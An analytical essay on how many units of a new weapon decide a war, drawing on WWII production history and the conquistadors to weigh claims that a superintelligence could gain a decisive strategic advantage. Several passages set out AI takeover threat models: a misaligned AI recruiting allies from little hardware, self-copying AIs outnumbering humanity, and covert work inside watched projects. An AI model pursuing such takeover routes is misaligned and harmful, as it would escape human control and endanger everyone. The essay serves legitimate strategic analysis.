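# How Many Units a Decisive Technology Needs: Few Devices, Mass Production and Superintelligence

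## What it means for a few units to decide an outcome

New weapons and machines differ enormously in how many of them it takes to change the course of a war. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, and Japan announced its surrender six days after the second. The air war over Europe ran on another scale altogether. Allied aircraft dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs there, by the count in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). The Survey was an official American inquiry into what bombing had achieved, and its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) put the losses at more than 18,000 American and 22,000 British planes. Armies have gone through tanks, and lately drones, by the thousand as well. (The Japanese case is less tidy than "two bombs" suggests. Allied planes also dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on the home islands,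 and historians still argue over how much the two atomic ones added.)

The same question now comes up about *superintelligence*, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research and strategy. Suppose such a system invented a powerful new weapon. If a handful of devices could settle a conflict, the weapon could be decisive almost as soon as it was invented, because the first working models would be enough. If it took a hundred thousand, someone would have to build factories first, and rivals would have months or years to notice, copy, bargain or attack.

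Views about that interval already affect the advice governments hear. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND, an American research institute, asked how Washington should respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of the tasks people do). Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would cut short the government's normal procedures. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, warn that if states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage, that belief could drive an all-out race.

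### Units and the effort behind them

A *unit* is one finished, usable device, such as a bomb, a tank, a codebreaking machine or a running copy of a program. The *decisive quantity* is the number of units needed to change the outcome of a conflict, and the *production ramp-up* is the period between the first working prototype and that quantity. A plant that makes ten units a month takes 20 months to make 200 but about six days to make two. A ramp-up can therefore be short either because the decisive quantity is small or because production is fast.

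Every unit depends on a *supporting effort*, meaning the people, materials, plants, carriers and information without which it does nothing. The size of that effort varies greatly between technologies. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale's blog series on how an AI-equipped actor might come to dominate the world, notes that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons a laboratory, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Copying a program takes seconds, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the effort behind it. Software is more likely to be limited by the hardware it runs on and by knowledge of the target's weaknesses.

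"Few units" and "little effort" are therefore separate claims, since it can take a whole industry to make two bombs. People often infer one from the other.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

Military writers use "decisive" loosely. It can mean that a weapon was *sufficient alone* and would have produced the outcome without any other cause. It can mean that the weapon was *necessary alongside other causes*, so the outcome would have been different without it, but it could not have produced that outcome by itself. Or it can mean only that the weapon *hastened the result*, and the same side would have won later without it.

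Writing about the bombing of Germany shifts between these meanings. The Survey concluded that "Allied airpower was decisive in the war in Western Europe." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* calls this verdict unequivocal, but a reader can take it in any of the three senses. Air Force Magazine (2011) comes closest to "necessary alongside other causes" when it describes airpower as "not the only decisive factor", because the Soviet army was meanwhile destroying German divisions at an astonishing rate. The preface to the Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* gives its task as studying the effects of bombing "in hastening the German defeat", a description that takes the defeat as given and concerns its timing.

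The number of units needed to decide an outcome depends on what "decide" means. A bomber force large enough to bring a surrender forward by some months may be far too small to win the war by itself. An estimate of the number needed is therefore not much use unless readers know which meaning applies.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Writers on AI use the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". "Decisive" here means sufficient, but it describes all the advantages together, so any one device need only be a necessary part of them.

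*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain such an advantage the "dominance doctrine". Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". It is still unclear what the advantage would consist of. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as a research question, along with whether cyberattacks would be enough and whether an AI could gain the advantage through persuasion and propaganda alone.

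Several authors have tightened Bostrom's definition. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* requires effective countermeasures against every move an opponent could make. pimpale requires both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. By that definition, a germ that kills 99% of humanity could give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never release it. An EA Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, points out that what counts as decisive depends on the period, since what would have conquered the world in the year 1000 may not do so now, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction.

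Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, with ten million deaths or more. An AI with this advantage could still lose the war that followed.

Nuclear retaliation is the main obstacle for a state that wants dominance today. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten a *second strike*, meaning retaliation with the weapons that survive an attack. pimpale describes several ways to do this: kill the leaders who would order the retaliation, disable every land-based and submarine-launched missile, or protect one's own population with shelters and missile defences. These tasks differ greatly in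 size. A command structure may have a few dozen targets, whereas a large arsenal has hundreds, some of them moving under the sea.

### A formula for the number of units

A simple formula ties the pieces together:

N = T / (p × k)

N is the number of units needed. T is the number of tasks to complete before the opponent adapts, p is the chance that one use succeeds, and k is the number of times one unit can be used in that period.

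If there are 100 targets and each attempt has a success rate of p = 0.5, an attacker using a single-use weapon such as a missile (k = 1) needs 100 / (0.5 × 1) = 200 of them. With a device that can be used 100 times before the opponent adapts (k = 100), the attacker needs 100 / (0.5 × 100) = 2. The number falls only because each device can be reused, since the success rate per attempt is the same. Bombes, the electromechanical machines that Britain used from 1940 to find the daily settings of the German Enigma cipher machine, were reusable in this way.

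Military analysts call this trade-off quantity versus quality, where N represents quantity and p and k represent quality. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which the MIT Security Studies Program summarises, treats it as one of four competitions that AI could change.

The result is an average, so it overstates what the attacker can count on. With 200 single-use weapons, and the chance to see each result before aiming the next, the attacker has only slightly better than even odds of destroying all 100 targets. About 225 weapons raise the odds to 95%. If the attacker must launch everything at once, two weapons per target leave each target a one-in-four chance of surviving, so about 25 remain. Getting the expected number of survivors below one takes seven weapons per target, or 700. The larger figure is the relevant one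 against nuclear forces because a single retaliatory hit could do intolerable damage, as the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) stresses in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. The formula also leaves out the fragility of small arsenals. Losing one of two reusable devices halves the number of attempts, while losing one of 200 missiles hardly matters.

T depends on the opponent as much as on the weapon. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, under the post *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), one commenter suggested that the United States might have dominated the world with the few atomic bombs of its first year, had it attacked Soviet cities and quickly replenished its stock. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities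 would not have crippled it. Nobody can test either claim, but precedent better supports the reply. The economist Thomas Schelling, by contrast, called Japan in August 1945 "defenseless" in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). The United States would have needed to do much more with the same small stockpile to defeat the Soviet Union than to defeat Japan.

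Schelling also makes a point about the time limit built into T. He writes that nuclear weapons can do little to defenseless people that could not be done with an ice pick. But they do it faster, which leaves less chance for anyone to stop and reconsider.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only tasks physically done, so it leaves out *coercion*, which means getting an opponent to yield through fear of what comes next rather than destroying its power to resist. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the sustained modern study of the subject to Schelling's book. In Schelling's account, brute force works when someone uses it, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. That power works only if the victim understands what the attacker wants, believes that more pain is coming, and believes that giving in will prevent it.

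Coercion depends on how many weapons the enemy believes the attacker has. Schelling argued that the political target of the two atomic bombs was "the survivors in Tokyo", and that their effect came from the shock and "the promise of more". If he was right, two bombs had the coercive effect of a larger arsenal that Japan's leaders had to imagine. Coercion can also fail when weapons are plentiful. Germany built many V-2 rockets to intimidate Britain, but it lacked what Schelling calls "a punitive payload worth carrying".

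Secrecy limits this shortcut. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which an owner can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which stop working once the other side learns of them. An owner can't threaten anyone with a weapon that must stay hidden, so it has to use the weapon and needs the full number that the formula gives. An attacker who means to destroy the victim whatever the victim does also needs the full number, because the victim gains nothing by surrendering.

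The calculation also leaves out adaptation, which can change p during a conflict. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides responded to the spread of drones with jamming and simple netting. If countermeasures reduce p from 0.5 to 0.1, the attacker in the example needs 1,000 single-use weapons instead of 200, or ten reusable devices instead of two. Adaptation may also come sooner than the attacker planned, which reduces k. These effects are much smaller in an attack that lasts an hour than in a campaign that lasts two years.

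N also does not measure the supporting effort. As Schelling notes, ordinary military action first had to bring American aircraft within range of Japan. A low N implies a short production run after the prototype, but it does not show how long the prototype took to develop, how much it cost, or how many ships, airfields and crews had to be in place when the units were used.

### Three views

People who discuss how superintelligence would affect the balance of power disagree about how many units of a new technology would be decisive, how long they would take to produce, or both. On the few-devices view, a superintelligence could design something so effective that a small batch would be enough. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described this possibility to a US Senate subcommittee as the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon".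 On the view that numbers decide, new weapons matter only in mass and need constant replacement as opponents adapt, so any advantage can grow only as fast as ordinary factories can produce them. On the automated-industry view, large numbers are needed, but AI-run plants would supply them quickly. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage from Aschenbrenner in which robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

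## The view that a few devices could be enough

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) contains the classic argument that a weapon can be so destructive that having more of it than the enemy gives little advantage. Bernard Brodie, then a naval theorist at Yale, stopped working on sea power and started the book within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013).

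### Brodie on the number of bombs

Brodie began with the damage one bomb can do. In the draft that he and his co-authors circulated in February 1946, he estimated that the Hiroshima bomb caused total destruction over about four square miles, with serious damage over some 27. He concluded that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world, and he put the number for New York at ten.

Brodie knew that comparing the atomic bomb with ordinary explosives could mislead. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy, so one explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT flattens only about 740 times the area that a single ton does. Ordinary bombers would still have needed at least 500 sorties to do what one aircraft did at Hiroshima. Some Army Air Forces officers tried to "deflate" the bomb by pointing out that two days of routine bombing would have done the same damage. Brodie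 answered that those 500 bombers, carrying atomic bombs, could destroy 500 Hiroshimas in the same time.

Defences that work well against ordinary weapons are not good enough against atomic bombs. On 28 August 1944, the best day of the defence against V-1 flying bombs, 97 of the 101 that approached England were shot down. Brodie wrote that if the four that reached London had been atomic, the survivors "would not have considered the record good."

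Brodie's claim about numbers follows from the limited supply of targets. The United States had 92 cities of more than 100,000 people, which together held about 29% of the population. Once an attacker had destroyed those cities, each further bomb would achieve much less. So if 2,000 bombs are enough for either side to ruin the other's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000. The argument holds only if targets are few and densely packed. Brodie wrote that "one does not shoot rabbits with elephant guns", and doubted that anyone would use such a scarce weapon on ships at sea or isolated factories.

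Brodie used "few" to mean few compared with shells or ordinary bombs. In his worked example, Country A believes that 500 bombs on target would eliminate Country B's industry. It owns 5,000, so nine out of ten can fail to reach their targets. In the formula N = T / (p × k), this means T = 500, p = 0.1 and k = 1. He thought 5,000 was a realistic stock for a great power that had been making bombs for ten or fifteen years. In this example, the argument for small numbers therefore assumes a decade or more of production.

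A critic writing for the Hoover Institution objects that the comparison of 2,000 bombs with 6,000 holds only if neither side defends its cities or reduces the other's weapons. This is a good objection, because the side with 6,000 could aim two bombs at each of its opponent's 2,000 and still have 2,000 left for cities, if it could find the opposing bombs. Brodie had made an exception for retaliation, and his conclusion depends on it. If a few bombs are enough, the victim can retaliate with the few that survive an attack, so he expected the bomb to deter war between two powers armed with it, whichever had more.

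A state with a monopoly on the bomb is in a different position. Frederick Dunn, who directed the Yale institute that produced the book, pointed out in his introduction that if every state gave up its bombs, a state that secretly built some would have no one to fear, and its "opportunities for world dominance would be breath-taking". Most writers who expect a superintelligence to win with small means have a similar monopoly in mind.

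### The arguments about superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the first full account of how an AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to KatjaGrace's summary of his chapter on the subject, leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next group. Such a lead would matter much more if AI progress accelerated sharply near the end, because a rival that started slightly later could still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence. The winning project might also be small if most of the necessary ideas were already public and little work remained. A small team would have no arms industry, so its inventions would have to work in small numbers or run on equipment that other people own.

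The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the same reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread and that their inventors usually sell them, because a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a jump on that scale was conceivable but unlikely.

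One participant replied that a project need not outproduce the world, because controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The few-devices view depends on this kind of leverage being available, whereas Christiano was measuring total output. Another participant added that a government facing even odds of hegemony or destruction would probably hold back, but an AI without that aversion to risk might go ahead. Such an AI could act with fewer units than a cautious government, because it would not need the extra ones that turn even odds into near certainty.

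Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "We'd Lose". According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the questions they answer in that chapter include whether critics can dismiss the imagined technologies as impossible science fiction and whether a superintelligence would take a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. The answers depend on what physics permits and how fast research can go, and military history can do little to settle either. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and raises three open questions, one of which is whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

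In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the most specific list of candidate weapons and describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They distinguish two advantages an AI-designed "superweapon" might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place, and a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the owner's mercy. Their examples range from a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure to sensors that reveal hidden submarines, and they add a category of "unknown unknowns".

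They give no number of units, and their list includes drones and missile interceptors, which armies usually need in quantity. The passage is better evidence that serious people expect decisive weapons than that they expect a few to be enough. Other scholars doubt that such weapons would be decisive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

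### Precedent and physical possibility

The view depends heavily on the claim that effect per unit can jump by orders of magnitude. That has happened at least once. Brodie described the atomic explosive as several million times more potent, pound for pound, than anything before it. But he stressed how unusual this was. He saw earlier "revolutionary" weapons as minor steps, each of which had prompted some response in good time. He thought the new weapons of the Second World War, with the partial exception of the bomb, were adaptations of scientific principles known long before the war.

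People have also announced such jumps too readily. When the physicist Patrick Blackett examined the popular belief that atomic bombs could win a war quickly and cheaply, he began by reminding readers that new weapons had prompted similar beliefs before (*Studies of War*, 1962). Precedent therefore shows that a jump can happen but gives little reason to expect one. The expectation that a superintelligence would find another rests on the possibility that physics allows devices human researchers have missed, and nobody can know in advance how many there are.

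Secrecy is another reason a planner might choose to use few devices, since each extra device adds a chance of discovery. Brodie made this point about smuggled atomic bombs, after the chemist Harold Urey had reportedly said that twenty of them, left in twenty American cities, could finish the country as a military power. Brodie thought that if agents got two or three bombs in, the authorities would probably find the fourth or fifth, and that one discovery would warn the victim of the whole plan. If each device has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.95 raised to the number of devices, which gives 90% for two devices, 36% for 20 and less than one in 28,000 for 200.

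A planner who must stay hidden thus has good reason to want a weapon that works in small numbers, but such a weapon may not be possible. Building even a few devices can still leave many traces. By the end of June 1945 the United States had spent or committed more than $1.2 billion on manufacturing facilities for the bomb, and Dunn noted that some scientists thought the scale of production would make secret programmes hard to conceal.

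Bostrom expected that governments could monitor very large AI projects fairly easily but might struggle to trace small ones that had been secret from the start. Eleven years later, Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that leading projects depend on data centres which rivals can watch and sabotage. If so, a superintelligence would have to start its secret work inside an organisation that other governments were already watching. That is harder than starting in a project they don't know about, though the AI's work might still be less visible than the data centre.

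The third claim is that if a device can copy itself, its builder has to make only the first unit, even though the decisive quantity may be enormous. Programs and living things already copy themselves. For machinery that would build complete copies of itself from raw materials, the argument is again that it is physically possible, with living cells as the evidence. The copies still need computers, energy or materials.

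In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that "merely human-level" AIs could win without a superweapon, because copying could let them quickly rival humanity in population and resources. If each running copy counts as a unit, this kind of victory would require many units.

### The conquistadors

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who faced the Aztecs. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group had already offered the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later developed the comparison at length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, so his figures are rough. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the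 Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European troops, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

The obvious reply is that these small forces did not win by themselves. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, by Kokotajlo's own count, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. Smallpox had also swept through the country, killing many on all sides. Cortés had first tried to rule the capital by holding the emperor hostage, but the inhabitants drove him out with heavy losses in July 1520. He took the city only after the epidemic and a general uprising of the Aztecs' enemies. Pizarro, too, arrived during a devastating plague, as well as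 a civil war.

After readers questioned him about the role of disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might work only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading three histories of the subject. Afonso's victories are his best evidence, since plague and civil war played no part in them. However, Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he too relied on local allies. It also matters how an epidemic weakens a state. If it only reduces the population, the Spaniards were still vastly outnumbered. If the deaths break the chain of command, the state may lose most of its strength at once, and its defeat is then much weaker evidence of the attackers' power.

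The comparison is even weaker as an argument about devices. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquistadors succeeded because they combined somewhat better technology with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. If he is right, the cannons and horses may have been necessary, but they were far from sufficient.

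In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo gave a version that fits the evidence better. He described conquest as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. A commenter who cited *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* added that the region's peoples were already hostile to one another and wanted allies of their own. The commenter also noted that the Spaniards left most local power structures in place for years afterwards.

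The argument survives in a reduced form, which is that a small group with a moderate edge can take over a much larger society if that society is divided and the group can recruit within it. An AI in the same position might start with very little hardware, and Kokotajlo suggests that it might need no new physical technology at all. But the comparison supports the view that a few conquerors could be enough, not that a few devices could, because the conquerors' allies supplied the large numbers. Nobody has a good count of the failed expeditions, either. Asked about them after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen in the Americas had found little and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world.

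Recruiting allies also takes time, which the target can use to respond. Cortés came close to destruction more than once during his two-year campaign. In Peru, Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

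## The view that numbers decide and take factories to build

Cortés and Pizarro got most of their soldiers from their allies' armies. A state fighting another industrial power usually has to manufacture weapons in large numbers instead, and people who think numbers decide such wars expect this to remain true when AI designs the weapons. In their view, a superintelligence might invent an excellent weapon but gain little from it until factories had built thousands.

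Most of the evidence comes from the Second World War. In 1943 the Allies built more than 60,000 tanks, while Germany and Japan together built fewer than 20,000, according to *With such overwhelming numbers, how could the Allies not win?*, a War Room article from the US Army War College. The Allies also built about three and a half times as many aircraft and seven times as many ships. An essayist for the Hoover Institution generalizes from cases like this that in a war of endurance between sides with equal political will, "mass will smother higher quality but inferior numbers". A victory with a few devices would normally break one of those two conditions, by ending the war quickly or by destroying the enemy's will to continue, so the rule could be a poor guide to a short war even if it holds for every long one.

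### Soviet and German tanks in 1943

The essayist cites the Battle of Kursk in 1943 as an example. Germany sent its new Panther tank against the Soviet T-34. The Panther's gun had the longer range, but more than 150 of the first 200 Panthers were out of action within 48 hours, mostly because they broke down, and the Soviet side had more tanks. The essayist says that 24,000 T-34s and 1,800 Panthers were built that year, and concludes that this "industrial arithmetic" was decisive.

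The Panther figure is about right, but the T-34 figure is far too high. Soviet factories built roughly 15,700 T-34s in 1943. In *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2000) puts Soviet output of all tanks and self-propelled guns at 24,000, a total that includes more than 3,000 light tanks. His figure for all German armour is 10,700. The essayist seems to have compared all Soviet armour with a single German model in its first year of production.

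| Output in 1943 | Soviet Union | Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essayist's figures | 24,000 | 1,800 | 13 to 1 |
| T-34s and Panthers | 15,710 | 1,849 | 8.5 to 1 |
| All tanks and self-propelled guns | 24,000 | 10,700 | 2.2 to 1 |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison, since a T-34 might meet any German tank, and it weakens the essayist's argument. An advantage of 13 to 1 would outweigh almost anything else, but at 2.2 to 1 losses matter a great deal. The essayist gives the losses at Kursk as 1,612 German armoured vehicles and more than 6,000 Soviet ones. At 1943 production rates, those losses equal about 1.8 months of German output and three months of Soviet output. The Soviet Union won despite losing more months of output, so the year's production can't explain the result by itself. Part of the explanation may be that in 1942, by Harrison's count, Soviet factories built four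 times as many armoured vehicles as German ones.

### How long the ramp-up took

The T-34 tank gives some idea of how quickly a state can mass-produce a good design when its survival depends on doing so. In June 1940 the Soviet leadership ordered 700 for that year, but History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production* lists only 183 as finished. Factories built about 3,000 in 1941 and 12,700 in 1942, so production took roughly two years to rise from the first deliveries to a thousand a month.

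They managed this despite having to move the main plant. As the Germans approached Kharkov in the autumn of 1941, 43 trains carried the factory's machinery east of the Urals, but only a tenth of the workers and a fifth of the engineers followed. Production resumed that December in a partly roofless plant. Engineers also reduced the work needed for each tank. At a factory in Gorky, making the parts for one hull took 36 hours by the end of 1941, down from 200 before the war.

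The tractor factory at Chelyabinsk finished its first T-34 only 32 days after receiving the order, but it had already been making T-34 components for months and heavy tanks for longer. Germany had a prototype of the Panther tank in September 1942 and soon aimed to build 600 a month, but it averaged 148 a month in 1943 and never exceeded 380. A shortage of machine tools for the hulls delayed the start of production, and Allied bombing later disrupted the plants.

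Harrison asks why Soviet industry outproduced German industry even though, by one estimate, a Soviet industrial worker before the war produced at most 40% as much as a German one. He rules out prewar capacity, natural resources and mobilisation plans, and attributes the Soviet lead to mass production. Soviet commanders accepted a small range of sturdy weapons that factories could make in long runs. German officers kept asking for new models and improvements, and at the start of 1944 German industry was making 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle, while Soviet industry was making six. Soviet war production came within 5% of its peak by the end of 1942, about 18 months before Germany's began to level off. Harrison reaches this explanation by elimination, so its strength depends on whether his list of alternatives is complete, and he admits that the documentation is very imperfect.

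If he is right, a superintelligence that sent its factories a better design every month might end up with fewer weapons than one that settled on a good design and kept it.

### Overy and O'Brien on why the Allies won

The historian Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) compares German and Soviet production. In 1943 Germany made 30 million tons of steel and the Soviet Union 8 million, according to *Victory Under Scrutiny*, The Wilson Quarterly's review of the book. Yet the Soviet Union built 24,000 tanks and Germany 17,000. (Harrison's German figure is much lower, probably because the two historians count different vehicles.) On Overy's figures, the Soviet Union built about five times as many tanks per ton of steel it produced.

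Overy argues that more is not necessarily better, and that the Allies had to relearn how to fight before their material advantage was of much use. Times Higher Education's *To Russia, with thanks* describes the book's leitmotif as "nothing in war is preordained". The events of 1941 support him. The Soviet Union had about 25,000 armoured vehicles when Germany invaded, and in the second half of that year it built 2,104 T-34s while Germany built 1,388 of its two main medium tanks. The Soviet army still spent most of the next year and a half in retreat.

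The historian Phillips Payson O'Brien gives production a larger role in *How the War Was Won* (2015), but he thinks historians have focused on the wrong weapons. The book opens with the claim that "There were no decisive battles in World War II." He argues that Allied air and sea power destroyed more than half of the Axis powers' equipment before it reached the battlefield. He counts weapons that factories never built because bombing or blockade had cut their supplies, and weapons lost between the factory and the front.

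O'Brien's case rests partly on what countries spent their money on. Reviewing the book in *World War II*, Harrison (2015) compiles the shares of late-war arms production that went to air and naval weapons: 83% in Japan, 74% in the United States, 65% in Germany and only 33% in the Soviet Union. These shares also help explain Overy's steel figures, since much German steel went into things other than tanks.

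Even the largest tank battle destroyed little compared with these totals. From Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview* reports O'Brien's estimate that German armoured losses at Kursk equalled 0.2% of the country's armaments production in 1943. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of 1,612 vehicles, about 15% of the armour Germany built that year, unless armoured vehicles made up little more than 1% of its armaments production. O'Brien is probably using a narrower count of losses. Even if the true figure were five times his, the losses at Kursk would have equalled only about 1% of that year's armaments production.

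Overy and O'Brien therefore differ on where a production advantage takes effect. Overy gives weight to campaigns such as Stalingrad and Kursk, and to how well each side used the weapons it had. O'Brien focuses more on the weapons the loser never managed to use. His point means that the earlier formula for the number of units must also count units lost before they get into action. An attacker who needs 200 missiles in action, and expects to lose half on the way, must build 400. The defender can raise that number by attacking railways and fuel plants, without finding a single missile. A long production run gives the defender more time to do this.

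Harrison accepts much of O'Brien's argument but thinks it goes too far. Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad as well as tanks and guns, and infantry still had to occupy its territory before the war could end. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, the air and sea war would have become far more difficult. He concludes that each country spread its effort across ships, planes and soldiers, so no single weapon or front was decisive. If he is right, nobody can say how many tanks it took to decide the war, because tanks were at most one necessary cause among others.

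### The slow spread of electricity

Overy and O'Brien describe countries making more of weapons they already understood. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, ask how long a new kind of technology takes to affect military strength. They study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These have uses across the economy and keep improving for a long time, but their full benefits depend on changes in related technologies. Ding's later book makes a similar case about economic power. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, summarises the book as arguing that long-run growth comes from wide adoption of such technologies rather than dominance in a few leading industries.

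In the late nineteenth century, many people expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons. The inventor of the Gatling gun claimed that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world. No such weapon appeared, but electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns, and gave factories the electric motors that made mass production possible.

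American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about forty years after the dynamo and the light bulb. In the two military uses of electricity that Ding and Dafoe traced in detail, even the early adopters did not use the equipment widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

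Ding and Dafoe then compare electricity with the submarine, a weapon with few other uses. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia came fairly close to Britain in submarines despite its weak shipbuilding industry, but it fell far behind in military electronics, where it lacked engineers and suppliers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders.

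This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study because both cases come from the same country and period. It also limits what the study implies about superintelligence, because a narrow weapon can spread much faster than a general-purpose technology, and with less industry behind it. Ding and Dafoe class nuclear weapons as narrow. The slow timetable they describe applies to AI as a whole, but a particular device that an AI designed might spread as quickly as the submarine did.

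Political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory deals with single innovations of this kind. He argues that a military's ability to adopt one depends on how much money it requires and how much the organisation must change to use it. A rich state can afford an expensive weapon that fits its existing habits, but a newer or more flexible force may be better suited to a cheap weapon that upsets such habits. The US Navy's trouble with radio was mostly organisational, since the sets were available long before officers accepted them.

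Ding and Dafoe agree that such factors matter for individual weapons, but they argue that a general-purpose technology also requires a large civilian industry to draw on. They therefore doubt Horowitz's suggestion that commercially driven AI could spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries. They estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it might not have its full military effect until around the 2050s. This estimate is extrapolated from one case, and they acknowledge that the autonomy of some AI systems has no parallel in electricity.

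### Drones, robots and the size of the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use this history to question whether the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. On one view they describe, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. AI may not speed up the manufacture of those weapons enough to give that advantage, at least in the short term, because robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

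Attributing this view to Ding and Dafoe is a loose reading of their work. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in weapons, and they say little about how many weapons an army needs. The claim about drones needs other support, such as how quickly armies have used them up in Ukraine.

Slow manufacturing matters because it gives rivals time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress in numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind, so the leader would need a large lead and would have to keep it. Rivals could catch up by stealing the leading model or training their own on its outputs, and they could sabotage or bomb the data centres it runs on. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and needs two years to build enough weapons, roughly as long as the T-34 took.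 A rival would reach the level of AI the leader started with when the ramp-up still had 18 months to go. The leader would still have more weapons, but others would already be building their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how large the lead is likely to be, because AI might also speed up AI research and widen the gap.

### Human labour in the precedents

Tanks, bombers and telephones all came from economies in which people did the research and the factory work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own account of the case for racing includes the reply that AGI could automate most or all labour, and that large groups of AI systems working together could greatly accelerate technological progress. If so, a timetable based on human workers might badly overestimate the delay.

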